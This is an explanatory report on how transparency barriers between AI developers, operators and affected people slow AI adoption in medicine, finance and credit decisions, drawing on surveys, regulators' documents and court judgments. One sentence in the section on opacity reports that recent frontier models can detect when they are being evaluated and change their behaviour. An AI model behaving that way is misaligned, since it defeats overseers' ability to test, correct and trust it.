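# Transparency barriers in designing and operating AI systems, and how they slow adoption in high-stakes settings

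## What can be hidden in an AI system, and from whom

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help lenders judge whether a borrower will repay and help hospitals identify patients who may soon get worse. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, until the system's outputs fit past examples. Engineers do not write out the rules themselves. The resulting model can be accurate even when nobody involved can say why it gave a particular output. People call such a model a black box because they can observe its inputs and outputs but very little of what happens in between.

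A transparency barrier is anything that keeps people from getting information they need about a system, and different people face different barriers. The developer, meaning whoever designs, trains or sells the system, may have all the model's weights and still not know why it works. The operator, such as a bank, hospital or airline, uses the system and is responsible for that use. It may know its own patients or customers well but never have seen the training data or the tests. The affected person, such as a patient or loan applicant, often knows least. Many writers argue that these gaps slow the adoption of AI where mistakes are costly. The claim is plausible, but it needs evidence in each case because price, weak performance or a shortage of staff can also delay deployment.

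### Transparency, interpretability and explainability

Transparency is the availability of usable information about a system's data, design, tests, limits and individual outputs. Interpretability is a narrower concept, the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns inputs into outputs. Explainability is the ability to give a particular audience reasons for what a system did, whether or not anyone can follow the model itself.

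Whether reviewers can access a system is separate from whether they can understand it. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, is a fairly simple statistical model. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, judges that any reviewer with statistical training and access to the tool could assess its reasoning, but trade-secret protection denies reviewers that access. By contrast, the developer of a large neural network, a model made of many layers of simple connected units, may publish every weight, and readers will still not learn from the weights why the network gave one answer and not another.

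Usage of the term "transparency" varies, and *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* notes that it is sometimes contradictory. *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles from the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts, treats explainability as one aspect of transparency. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, lists "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. A hospital that asks for a transparent product may therefore receive either a document about test results or a reason beside each score, and the vendor can fairly claim that either one meets the request. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) argues that questions about interpretability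 should always specify who has to interpret the system.

Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as why an alert went off for the patient in bed 12. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, for example which measurements weigh most across all patients. The patient's nurse mostly wants a local explanation, while the committee deciding whether to buy the system needs a global one. Jessica Newman's *Explainability won't save AI*, published by Brookings, describes a 2020 study of 20 organisations that used explanation methods, based on roughly 30 interviews. Local methods were the most common, and interviewees found global ones much harder to put in place. Most of the deployments served the organisations' own engineers, who used them to check their models.

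An inherently interpretable model is simple enough to read directly, so it serves as its own explanation. For example, a scorecard might give two points for a fast pulse and three for low blood pressure, with a doctor called at five points. A nurse can redo the sum, which is the whole reason for the call. A post-hoc explanation is produced by a separate method after the model has run, and often lists the inputs that seem to have mattered most. Its weak point is faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what actually produced the output. A nurse may find the listed factors convincing even though the model relied on something else. The scorecard avoids that risk but may be less accurate. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that this trade-off exists but conclude that the loss of accuracy varies and may often be small.

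### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell traced the opacity of AI systems to three sources, and later writers have relied heavily on her division. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates the sources as deliberate corporate or state secrecy; technical illiteracy, since reading code is a specialist skill; and a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in very many dimensions and the way people reason.

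Developers and operators usually defend secrecy by saying that competitors would copy the system or that applicants would game it. The law professors Cofone and Strandburg think both defences justify far less secrecy than companies claim. Trade-secret law is based on the assumption that rivals can eventually take a product apart and learn from it. Rivals can learn little from a decision system this way, because its outputs go to many separate people and often only the operator can evaluate them. Cofone and Strandburg liken these systems to what economists call credence goods, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them. They propose disclosure that varies with the audience, and they argue that regulators can ordinarily require disclosure of facts about training data and key design choices without harming innovation. When a public body commissions a custom system, the price already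 covers the cost of innovation, so there is little reason for secrecy.

When people can't understand a system because they lack the skill, the remedies are teaching, specialist staff and plain language. A hospital learns nothing from a validation study (an independent check that a model is fit for its intended use) if nobody there can read it. But the line between lack of skill and complexity is blurred. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that people competent to understand a machine in principle may be unable to in practice, because the model has too many connections for anyone to go through.

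The scale and form of learned models make them opaque even to the people who build them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* uses two terms from Anders Søgaard to describe this. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the training data led to the model's weights; small changes in the data, even in the order of the examples, can alter the result. Inference opacity means that experts cannot say why, in general, the model turns a given input into a given output. According to *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, the developers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could not explain its moves against human champions.

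The remedies for this kind of opacity are indirect: a simpler model, a post-hoc explanation, heavier testing or tighter rules of use. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) gives the example of a chest X-ray model that its developers cannot interpret. The hospital's protocols restrict what the model may do on its own and require staff to document each diagnostic decision.

A remedy for opacity achieves little if it addresses the wrong source. Publishing source code does not help a patient who cannot read it, and teaching nurses statistics does not give them access to a vendor's test files. There is less agreement on which source is hardest to address. According to *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, better regulation and education can reduce secrecy and illiteracy, but complexity is inherent in machine learning. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial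 Explanations* argues nearly the opposite, that explanation tools can help with both illiteracy and complexity, while secrecy is hard to remove and in some cases should remain. Both positions underrate Cofone and Strandburg's point that whoever builds a decision system chooses its algorithm, so some of the complexity that seems inherent is a design choice.

Disclosure also has limits for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Rost notes that recent ones can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour during it, and that full access to weights and training logs does not solve this problem.

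### A hospital alert, from training data to bedside

A hospital alert might estimate every hour how likely a ward patient is to need intensive care within a day. The developer, starting with old records from several hospitals, has to choose which event the model should predict. Transfers to intensive care are easy to count, but they depend partly on whether a bed was free, so the model may learn about bed supply as well as illness. The choice of event can affect every score the alert produces, but may not be shown on the screen.

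The developer then trains the model, tests it on records held back from training, and sells it. The hospital that buys it connects its own laboratory codes and monitors to the model's inputs and chooses the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more sick patients but interrupts nurses more often. A nurse sees the score, perhaps with a few contributing factors, and decides whether to call a doctor. If the call leads to treatment and the patient recovers on the ward, the alert may later look like a false alarm in the hospital's records.

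Some knowledge of an AI system is lost each time the system is handed over. The FDA principles list much of the information that should accompany the product: the characteristics of the training and test data, patient groups that the data represent poorly, known failure modes, confidence intervals, and situations in which a hospital's inputs will not match the data used to develop the model. They also recommend telling buyers how to test the device on site. They recommend disclosing the model's logic only when it is available and easily understood, a condition that many neural networks will not meet.

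| Who | What they need to ask | What they can usually see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the model work, and where will it fail? | Code, weights, training data, test results | The reasons behind the weights; the buyer's patients; what staff do after an alert |
| Operator: hospital management | Does it work on our patients, and would we notice if it stopped? | Local records, alert counts, the vendor's documents | Training records, full test results, the model itself |
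| Operator: nurse or doctor | Why this patient, why now, and should I act? | The patient, the chart, the score | How the score came about; how often similar alerts were wrong |
| Affected person | Did AI play a part in my care, and can I question the result? | Their own symptoms, what staff tell them | Often, that the system exists |
| Regulator | Does the evidence support the intended use, and is anyone coming to harm? | The developer's submission, incident reports | Daily use on each ward |

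A patient's first question is whether AI was used at all, and it is easy to overlook. *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* separates this concern from the question of why an algorithm reached a decision. The two need different kinds of transparency, because a notice can disclose that AI was used without explaining the decision.

Tomsett and colleagues divide the parties more finely, separating people who work the system directly from those who make decisions with its help, and adding the people whose data trained it, who may not know it exists. They could not agree on who the decision-maker is when a system advises doctors, because the doctor acts on the advice and answers for it, but the patient ultimately chooses the treatment. If the patient is the decision-maker, an explanation suited only to clinicians is not enough. Outside medicine, Smith, Chopra and colleagues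 (2026) surveyed 400 users, builders and policymakers in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* and found that current transparency practice serves builders of generative AI better than its users.

### Transparency as answerability

*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) builds on these differences to propose that a system is transparent to a role to the degree that the role's legitimate questions can be answered from the system's structure. Legitimate questions come from rights and duties that the role already has. A doctor, for example, has to justify a treatment whether or not software suggested it.

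A role R is a triple ⟨Q, S, V⟩. Q is the set of questions that people in the role need answered. S is what they know from documents or training about how the system is built. V is what they can observe in the running system, such as logs and individual scores. Brännström and colleagues compare S to a manual in a drawer and V to a wall of live gauges, which nobody can interpret without the manual and which the manual cannot replace. Access settles a question when what people in the role know is compatible with exactly one of its possible answers. The system is transparent to R if S settles every question in Q about structure and V settles every question in Q about actual cases.

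Under the paper's test, seeing only some of a system's inputs may not be enough to explain its output. Suppose a nurse's screen shows six measurements that feed a risk score but doesn't disclose a seventh input. The six measurements may have produced the score, or the seventh input may have overridden them. By this test, the nurse can conclude that the patient's record led to the score, but cannot treat the six measurements as the explanation.

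Brännström and colleagues tried the method on a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores the answer to each question separately and gives recruiters a ranked list. More than ten hours of interviews with the developer and the municipality's staff, together with company and municipal documents, revealed that outsourced human scorers assessed a minority of candidates and that the output did not show which ones. A rejected candidate would know what they had said, but would probably wrongly imagine a single assessor following the conversation. An appeals assessor could see each answer with its score and notice that good answers had earned low marks, but could not find out whether a person or a model had given them.

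Which questions could be answered also depended on how the municipality might use the tool, even though the software was the same in each case. If the tool only filtered out applicants who lacked hard requirements, recruiters could tell whether a candidate met the criteria. If its ranking replaced their own scoring, they could tell only in part. If an automatic cut-off removed candidates before any recruiter looked, they could not tell at all for those candidates. Under the old process, selection meetings left few records, so an assessor could not check whether staff had followed the procedure. Adding the tool's scoring would have let the assessor check this in part.

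Both faults could be fixed. The municipality began to log its informal decisions, and the developer had to disclose which candidates human scorers had assessed. However, this evidence comes from a single assessment by an auditing firm that Brännström co-owns. The definition also does not cover whether the person who gets an answer can understand it, which is a serious omission when that person is a nurse with only a minute to spare.

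### High stakes, regulation and adoption

A setting is high-stakes when a wrong or unfair output can seriously damage someone's health, safety, liberty or livelihood. It is regulated when a law or a supervisor requires somebody to show that a system is fit for use or to give reasons for a decision, with penalties for failing to do so. In the US, for example, Rost describes how the FDA reviews evidence before a medical device goes on sale and can later recall it or withdraw its authorisation. Brännström and colleagues stress that the stakes depend more on how a system is used than on its software. A hospital could use the same risk model to help plan next week's staffing or to decide whether a nurse calls a doctor tonight.

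Poor transparency might delay a deployment, narrow it or end it. Narrower use is the easiest of the three to document, because somebody usually writes the restriction down. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify how COMPAS worked. It allowed judges to keep using the tool, but only as advice, with written warnings about its limits.

Organizations have also abandoned AI tools, often for mixed reasons. Rost reports that several US jurisdictions have restricted or withdrawn sentencing tools after criticism. Critics of COMPAS objected to its secrecy, but they also had evidence that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants and predicted reoffending little better than untrained volunteers. Better information, rather than secrecy, led Amazon to drop an experimental tool for screening CVs. Cofone and Strandburg recount that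 tests had shown it disadvantaged women.

Delay is the hardest of the three to establish, because it takes either dates and a stated reason or a comparison with similar operators that had better information. The municipality's assessment found faults before the tool went into use, but Brännström and colleagues do not report that these faults delayed anything. The FDA principles state that consistent information encourages adoption, and *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* repeats a warning that opacity may "impede the uptake of these tools into practice". Both are expectations about how buyers and clinicians will behave, and neither is supported by a measurement of how long anyone waited.

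## British financial firms in 2026: knowledge of systems built and systems bought

British banks and insurers build some of their AI systems and buy others from vendors, so a survey of them can compare what operators know about each kind. The Bank of England, which supervises banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), runs such a survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers. The Bank of England published their fourth survey since 2019, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, on 26 October 2026.

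The survey was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), a law firm's note written while the survey was open. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a trade-press account of the results, reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version, which had detailed questions about AI agents. The answers are self-reported, and firms that have done a lot with AI may have been more likely to reply. The regulators present the results as evidence about the participants only.

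### Knowledge of built and bought systems

An insurer that wants to detect fraudulent claims can build a model or buy a tool. If its staff build the model, they know which past claims they trained it on, who decided which of those claims were fraudulent, and which earlier versions they rejected. If the insurer buys a tool, it gets scores, the vendor's documents and the promises in the contract. Its staff can run the tool on old claims whose outcome they know and count the mistakes. But they can't learn from this test what the vendor's own tests found, or whether the training data included a kind of fraud that the insurer has not yet seen.

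*Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves, while 24% claimed it for third-party systems. For bought systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts. A contract can require a vendor to pay for damage or announce changes, but a claims handler cannot use it to work out why the tool flagged a particular customer. Regulated firms remain responsible for due diligence and risk management even when they buy a system from a vendor.

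"Deep knowledge" is a self-rating. Since even a neural network's developers often cannot explain its individual outputs, the 77% probably reflects access to records and colleagues more than interpretability. This matters little for the comparison with vendor systems, because a bank that buys a neural network faces the same complexity and also lacks the records.

The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of 118 firms. Of those that used AI or planned to, 46% said they only partially understood their AI technologies, and 34% said they understood them completely. The Bank attributed the lack of understanding largely to third-party models. The survey asked about built and bought systems together, so comparing its results with the 2026 figures can't show a trend, but both surveys link the problem to third-party systems.

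In 2024, 81% of firms using AI used at least one method of explaining their models, and more than half used three or more. The most common was feature importance (72%), which ranks a model's inputs by how much they contribute to its predictions. Shapley values (64%) estimate each input's contribution by considering all possible combinations of inputs. A bank can sometimes apply such methods to a bought model, if the vendor lets it submit many altered inputs and record the results. It might then learn that a customer's recent change of address raised the fraud score, but not where the training data came from. This helps explain why four in five firms used explanation methods but only one in three claimed complete understanding.

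The mix of models has also moved away from the kind that these methods suit best. In 2024 the most common type, at 32% of uses, was gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees and usually works on a table of named inputs. By 2026, DIGIT notes, generative AI made up 56% of reported systems. A ranking of inputs is much less meaningful when the input is a customer's letter than when the inputs are income, age of account and missed payments.

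### Bought systems in important work

The regulators asked firms to rate each system's materiality, meaning how significant its effects are. A rating could reflect the amount of money or number of customers involved, the importance of the decisions the system informs, and its possible effect on the firm's solvency. The following summary combines the 2024 report with the accounts by DIGIT and Wraight.

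| | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responding firms that use AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Third-party share of all reported systems | 17% | 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality share of all reported systems | – | 16% | about 7% |
| Third-party share of high-materiality systems | – | 35% | 53% |

Wraight points out that the number of high-materiality systems rose even as their share fell from 16% to 7%, so the fall does not mean that firms withdrew AI from important work. For the share to fall while the number rose, the total number of reported systems must have more than doubled. Part of that growth comes from more firms responding, and the regulators warn that changes in respondents and in the survey's scope limit comparison between years.

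Calculations from the same figures suggest that the role of vendors has changed. In 2026 firms rated 7% of their systems as high-materiality, and vendors supplied 53% of those, or about 3.7% of all systems. Bought systems made up 39% of the total, so roughly one in ten of them was high-materiality, compared with about one in twenty systems built in-house. In 2024 the two rates were nearly equal, at about one in six. Firms now buy a larger share of their high-materiality AI than of their other AI, although they say they know less about the systems they buy.

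These figures do not show that firms poorly understand half of their important systems, because some are percentages of systems and others are percentages of firms. The ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total, while almost half of firms reported ten systems or fewer, so a few large banks strongly affect any percentage of systems. The figures for deep knowledge are percentages of firms, so a small broker counts as much as an international bank. Large banks may have staff who can question a vendor closely, in which case they would understand their important purchases better than the 24% suggests.

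The percentages also make the boundary between built and bought look sharper than it is. In their 2024 survey, the regulators counted a use as third-party when an outside company did most of its development or deployment. An assistant that a bank's own engineers build around another company's language model might be counted either way. Human resources and risk and compliance relied most on third parties in that survey, for 65% and 64% of their uses. The reliance in risk and compliance is awkward because a bank expects those staff, among others, to scrutinize its other systems.

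The Treasury has designated companies from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups as critical third parties, and regulators were due to start overseeing them on 13 July 2026. That oversight concerns the resilience of their services, so it addresses financial firms' dependence on vendors but not their lack of knowledge about the systems they buy. A bank can still get a model through a reliable cloud service without ever seeing the data it was trained on.

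### Agents and checks after launch

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task in several steps, such as finding a customer's records, drafting a reply and sending it. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. The survey distinguished four grades of autonomy, and a firm could report more than one. Agents supported human decisions at 80% of firms, executed actions within predefined rules at 46%, and had conditional autonomy, with certain actions needing a person's approval, at 22%. Only 2% of firms had broadly autonomous agents, which could start and finish actions with little real-time human involvement.

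A bank's complaints desk could use agents at all four levels of autonomy. An agent might suggest a refund and leave the decision to staff. Under fixed rules, it might repay any duplicate fee below £20. With conditional autonomy, it could handle whole complaints but would have to ask before offering a larger sum. A broadly autonomous agent would look for customers with grievances and settle with them.

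Firms also kept agents away from some kinds of work. The most common uses were internal productivity and coding. Agents sent automated messages to customers at 16% of firms, or 34% including planned deployments. At most 9% of firms used agents, or planned to within a year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

Firms seem to have adopted AI agents quickly but narrowly. Poor transparency could be one reason, since a manager who can't reconstruct why an agent did something has good cause to keep it away from payments. But firms also have other reasons for caution. A payment to the wrong account is hard to recover however well the bank understands the agent, and about 57% of respondents rated the current risk of AI-related cyber threats at scale as high or severe. The autonomy figures are compatible with poor transparency, these other risks, or both.

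The 2% in 2026 is a share of firms, while the 2% in 2024 was the share of uses that involved fully autonomous decisions. The two figures therefore don't show that autonomy has stood still since 2024.

Checks become less common once a system is running. Among firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. These later checks matter more for a bought system than for one built in-house, because the buyer cannot inspect the model and learns mostly from how it behaves, and the vendor may replace the model after the buyer has tested it. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence consortium minutes* (2025) list disruption from model updates among the risks identified at a consortium workshop.

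A firm that neither knows a system well nor monitors it in use depends on the vendor or a customer's complaint to discover a fault. The headline percentages do not show how many firms lack both knowledge and monitoring. The half of firms that monitor their systems may well be the ones that buy the most.

### The same divide outside finance

Smith and colleagues surveyed builders, policymakers and users of generative AI from October 2025 to April 2026 and asked them how well current transparency practice reflected their needs. Of the 94 builders, 53% answered "very well", compared with 49% of the 56 policymakers and 28% of the 250 end-users.

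These groups do not match the developers and operators of a regulated industry. The end-users came mainly from Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research, and qualified because they used generative AI. Most were not professional operators responsible for a system at a bank or hospital, so the 28% cannot represent the views of loan officers or nurses. The builders included product staff who integrate generative models into products, some of whom presumably work with models that another company trained.

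The survey is more useful for its detail on what people wanted but did not find. Smith and colleagues listed 13 features, such as source citations, confidence indicators, independent audits and information about training data. Respondents rated the importance of each on a five-point scale and said whether the tool they used offered it. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available. For end-users, importance averaged about 82 and availability about 47, a gap of 35 points. The gap was about 22 points for policymakers and less than 20 for builders. All three groups rated the features about equally important, so the gaps differ almost entirely because of availability.

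The largest shortfall for end-users was in confidence indicators, which estimate how likely a system's output is to be correct. This shortfall was 55 points for end-users, compared with about 30 for each of the other two groups.

Subtracting a percentage of people from an importance rating is a rough procedure, and the size of the gap has no natural meaning. A bigger problem is that Smith and colleagues left out everyone who did not know whether a feature existed, which for independent audits meant 121 of the 400 respondents. Someone who cannot find out whether anybody has audited a tool surely has a transparency problem, but the measure excludes them.

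Some of the information that end-users reported as missing may have been available in places they would never look. Only 32% of them had heard of or used model cards, the structured documents in which developers state a model's purpose, data, performance and limits, compared with 76% of builders. Similarly, a vendor's documents don't help a bank's branch staff if they go no further than the procurement department.

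One part of the survey put builders in a position close to that of a firm buying AI. They read two scenarios, a routine information task and a choice between AI models for a product, and picked the three features that would help them most in each. For the routine task, 56% chose at least one governance feature, such as audits, benchmarks or training data, compared with 77% for the model choice. The share who wanted to know the limits on a model's proper use rose from 15% to 38%. People choosing a system want evidence about the system as a whole, and a bank needs the same from its vendor before signing a contract.

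The survey cannot show whether poor transparency keeps anyone from adopting AI, because all the end-users had already adopted it.

### Transparency among the barriers to adoption

In the regulators' 2026 survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on their use of third-party AI, according to Wraight. Only information security and operational resilience came higher, at 40%. When asked about governance difficulties, 54% chose applying model risk management to vendors' models, and 49% chose overseeing systems that third parties provide or materially influence. Model risk management is the set of routines by which a bank keeps track of its models, has independent staff validate them and limits their use.

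The 2024 survey asked about constraints on AI in general and how large each one was. The Bank of England reported three leading non-regulatory constraints, and data protection was the leading regulatory one.

| Constraint, 2024 (share of firms) | Large | Medium | Small | Large or medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | 19% | 32% | 30% | 51% |
| Lack of talent or skills | 25% | 32% | 24% | 57% |
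| Appropriate transparency and explainability | 16% | 38% | 25% | 54% |
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23% | 29% | 10% | 52% |

The Bank ranked safety first among the non-regulatory constraints. Counting only large constraints puts skills first and transparency last of the four, but transparency rises to second when medium constraints are included. The exact order means little because, with 118 firms in the survey, a difference of three percentage points is three or four firms. The table does indicate that transparency was a common worry for British firms in 2024, though seldom their biggest.

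These answers are opinions about causes. A manager who ticks "limited transparency" may be thinking of a purchase the firm abandoned, or of one it completed after frustrating exchanges with the supplier. Third-party systems rose from 33% to 39% of the total while a third of firms called the opacity of such systems a major constraint, and the third-party share rose most where the stakes were highest. This is evidence against the claim that firms will not buy systems they cannot understand. Firms might still have bought sooner, or used the systems more widely, had they known more about them. A firm short of skills might buy an opaque system anyway, because building its own would require scarce specialists.

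For the economy as a whole, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) rests on a sounder sample. Between January and April 2026, interviewers completed 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of British businesses and followed up 50 of them in depth. The study repeats topics from a first wave in 2025 to learn whether businesses have overcome earlier barriers or met new ones. It is a weaker guide to high-stakes settings. Its seven case studies include a hotel, a coach company, a fashion retailer and an arts organisation, but no bank, insurer or hospital. Its interviewees, like the regulators' respondents, can say what they believe slowed them down, but the study does not compare firms that differed only in how much they knew about a system.

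### How firms say delays arise

The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) describes the mechanism more fully. It reports the main points from three roundtables that the Bank held with regulated firms in late 2025, without saying who made them. One roundtable was for challenger banks and large UK-focused banks, one for global banks and one for insurers. Observers from the FCA and the Treasury attended.

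Participants described delays at several stages of a deployment. Negotiations with AI vendors went slowly because vendors varied in how well they knew the compliance requirements of regulated firms. Data protection law sometimes required a formal impact assessment, which several participants said slowed their plans. International firms also had to reconcile different national rules. All of these delays could occur even with a model as easy to read as a scorecard.

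Opacity becomes a problem when a firm's second-line risk staff, who independently check the business units' work, review the system. The Bank's summary says that their caution "may delay AI deployment pipelines", and gives as possible reasons a shortage of AI expertise and a wish to demonstrate comprehensively that the firm meets supervisors' expectations. Validation has traditionally emphasised how a model's inputs lead to its outputs, but several participants said that this was no longer tenable or fully effective for increasingly complex models. If a risk officer expects an account of a model's inner workings and nobody can give one, the officer has to reject the system, wait or accept some other kind of evidence.

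On this account, a model's complexity causes delay only when there is also a requirement that the model be understood. Several participants wanted to change that requirement, suggesting that risk management put more weight on testing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. This could speed up adoption without making any model easier to understand, but it would rely on monitoring, which only about half of firms in the 2026 survey reported doing.

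Participating firms that want lighter validation have a reason to tell the Bank that current validation is unsustainable, and firms talking to their own supervisor have a reason to be polite about its rules. Participants praised the PRA's approach, and several called its statement on model risk management pragmatic. They disagreed over whether risk functions were too cautious. A delay serves its purpose if the review stops a faulty system from reaching customers, but the summary doesn't include the number of systems delayed, weeks lost or faults found.

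Some participants asked the regulators to share examples of good and bad practice. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October, provides such examples from the regulator's supervision and AI testing schemes. Several participants also suggested that the Bank could bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for AI vendors. That proposal is more directly relevant to the gap between 77% and 24%, because standards could specify what a vendor has to tell every regulated buyer, so a small insurer would not have to negotiate for that information alone. Others expected the market to produce such standards eventually, but accepted that firms would lose opportunities in the meantime.

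## Credit refusals: turning a score into reasons

A phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month mobile contract because an automated assessment rated her creditworthiness too low. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such ratings. Only that firm knew how the score was produced, so the phone company was in the same position as the British banks that buy AI systems. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know how the firm had arrived at her score. Her dispute eventually led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union on what a company must explain about an automated decision.

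### What the European court required

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision rests solely on automated processing and seriously affects them. Dun & Bradstreet had not itself refused CK anything, but the court had already ruled in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a score can count as the decision. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the law firm Arthur Cox, this happens when another company "draws strongly" on the score in making or refusing a contract. The developer of a score may therefore owe an explanation directly to the person scored. This helps applicants because the operator may have only a number to pass on.

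The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the logic. The firm had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it went to court arguing that anything further was protected as a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found the firm's explanation insufficient. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the firm had done enough, although CK had received nothing new. She took the city to court. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the firm's information was wrong as well as insufficient, because the score it had shown CK indicated very good credit standing, while the firm had actually assessed her as unable to pay €10 a month.

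An expert appointed by the Vienna court listed what the firm would have to hand over:

- the personal data it had used, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the formula behind the score
- the value CK had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data earned the same value
- a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers

With all this, someone who was good with numbers could recompute CK's score and check it against other people's.

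The Court of Justice set a different standard. It held that CK could require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. A company must explain its system even if the system is complex. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have altered the result.

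The reasoning depends on the purpose of the right, which is to help people use their other GDPR rights to give their view of a decision and contest it. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK an equation with forty coefficients, she would have had everything the score depended on but probably wouldn't have known what to dispute. The "equal weighting" explanation was easy to read, but it also failed. The court held that if the actual assessment differed from the one shown to CK, the firm had to explain how it had obtained the actual result. An explanation therefore has to be faithful to the actual assessment as well as simple.

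The court held that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion for trade secrets. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a business secret. A company that claims secrecy must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. This resembles Cofone and Strandburg's proposal that disclosure should vary with its audience. The law blog Data Protection Report questions whether every authority has the technical expertise to judge such material, and notes that companies do not know, before handing it over, what assurances of confidentiality they will get. It adds that the judgment leaves unclear what a company must provide when even its developers do not fully understand how a model reaches its decisions.

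The judgment came more than five years after the Austrian ruling it was meant to help enforce, and returned the case to Vienna. It mentions no interruption to Dun & Bradstreet's scoring business. Here, poor transparency delayed the person asking for an explanation, while the scoring system was already in use.

### Specific reasons in American lending

American lenders must give reasons for refusing credit even if the applicant doesn't go to court. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to notify a refused applicant, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either state its specific reasons or explain how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is "insufficient", according to the text quoted in the bankers' forum thread *Reg B adverse action*.

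The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, gives the details in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, and the creditor may not leave out any principal reason. According to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so the letter can cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If the age of an applicant's car was a reason, the creditor must disclose it even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

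The American duty is wider than the GDPR right in that it also covers refusals decided by people, but it requires less explanation. A letter containing only the words "length of residence" could satisfy the commentary, while the European court requires an explanation that lets people understand how their data led to the result.

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB issued two circulars applying these rules to complex models. It announced the first, CFPB (2022), as protection against "black-box" credit models. Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a law firm's alert, reports the bureau's warning that a creditor may break the law by using a model so complex that the creditor cannot say why it refused someone. The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), covers how lenders use the bureau's sample forms, which include a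 checklist of common reasons for refusal. A lender whose model uses unusual data may tick whichever box comes closest. The circular gives the example of an algorithm that rejects an applicant because of their profession. A letter citing "insufficient projected income" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of future earnings.

Neither circular is in effect today. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the bureau gave three reasons: it wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, it was cutting back its enforcement, and it saw no reason to think that companies relied on non-binding documents. It added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final"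 and that it would not prioritise enforcement against companies that departed from the guidance during its review.

The legal duty to give reasons survived because the circulars had only interpreted it. The 2023 circular took its rule against ticking the closest box from the existing commentary on Regulation B's sample forms. The CFPB's April 2026 amendments to Regulation B concerned disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. A lender still has to name the applicant's profession if that was the reason. Federal action against a lender that doesn't is now less likely, but state authorities can also enforce the law. Some states are adding duties of their own. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account,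 and to give them a way to correct mistakes.

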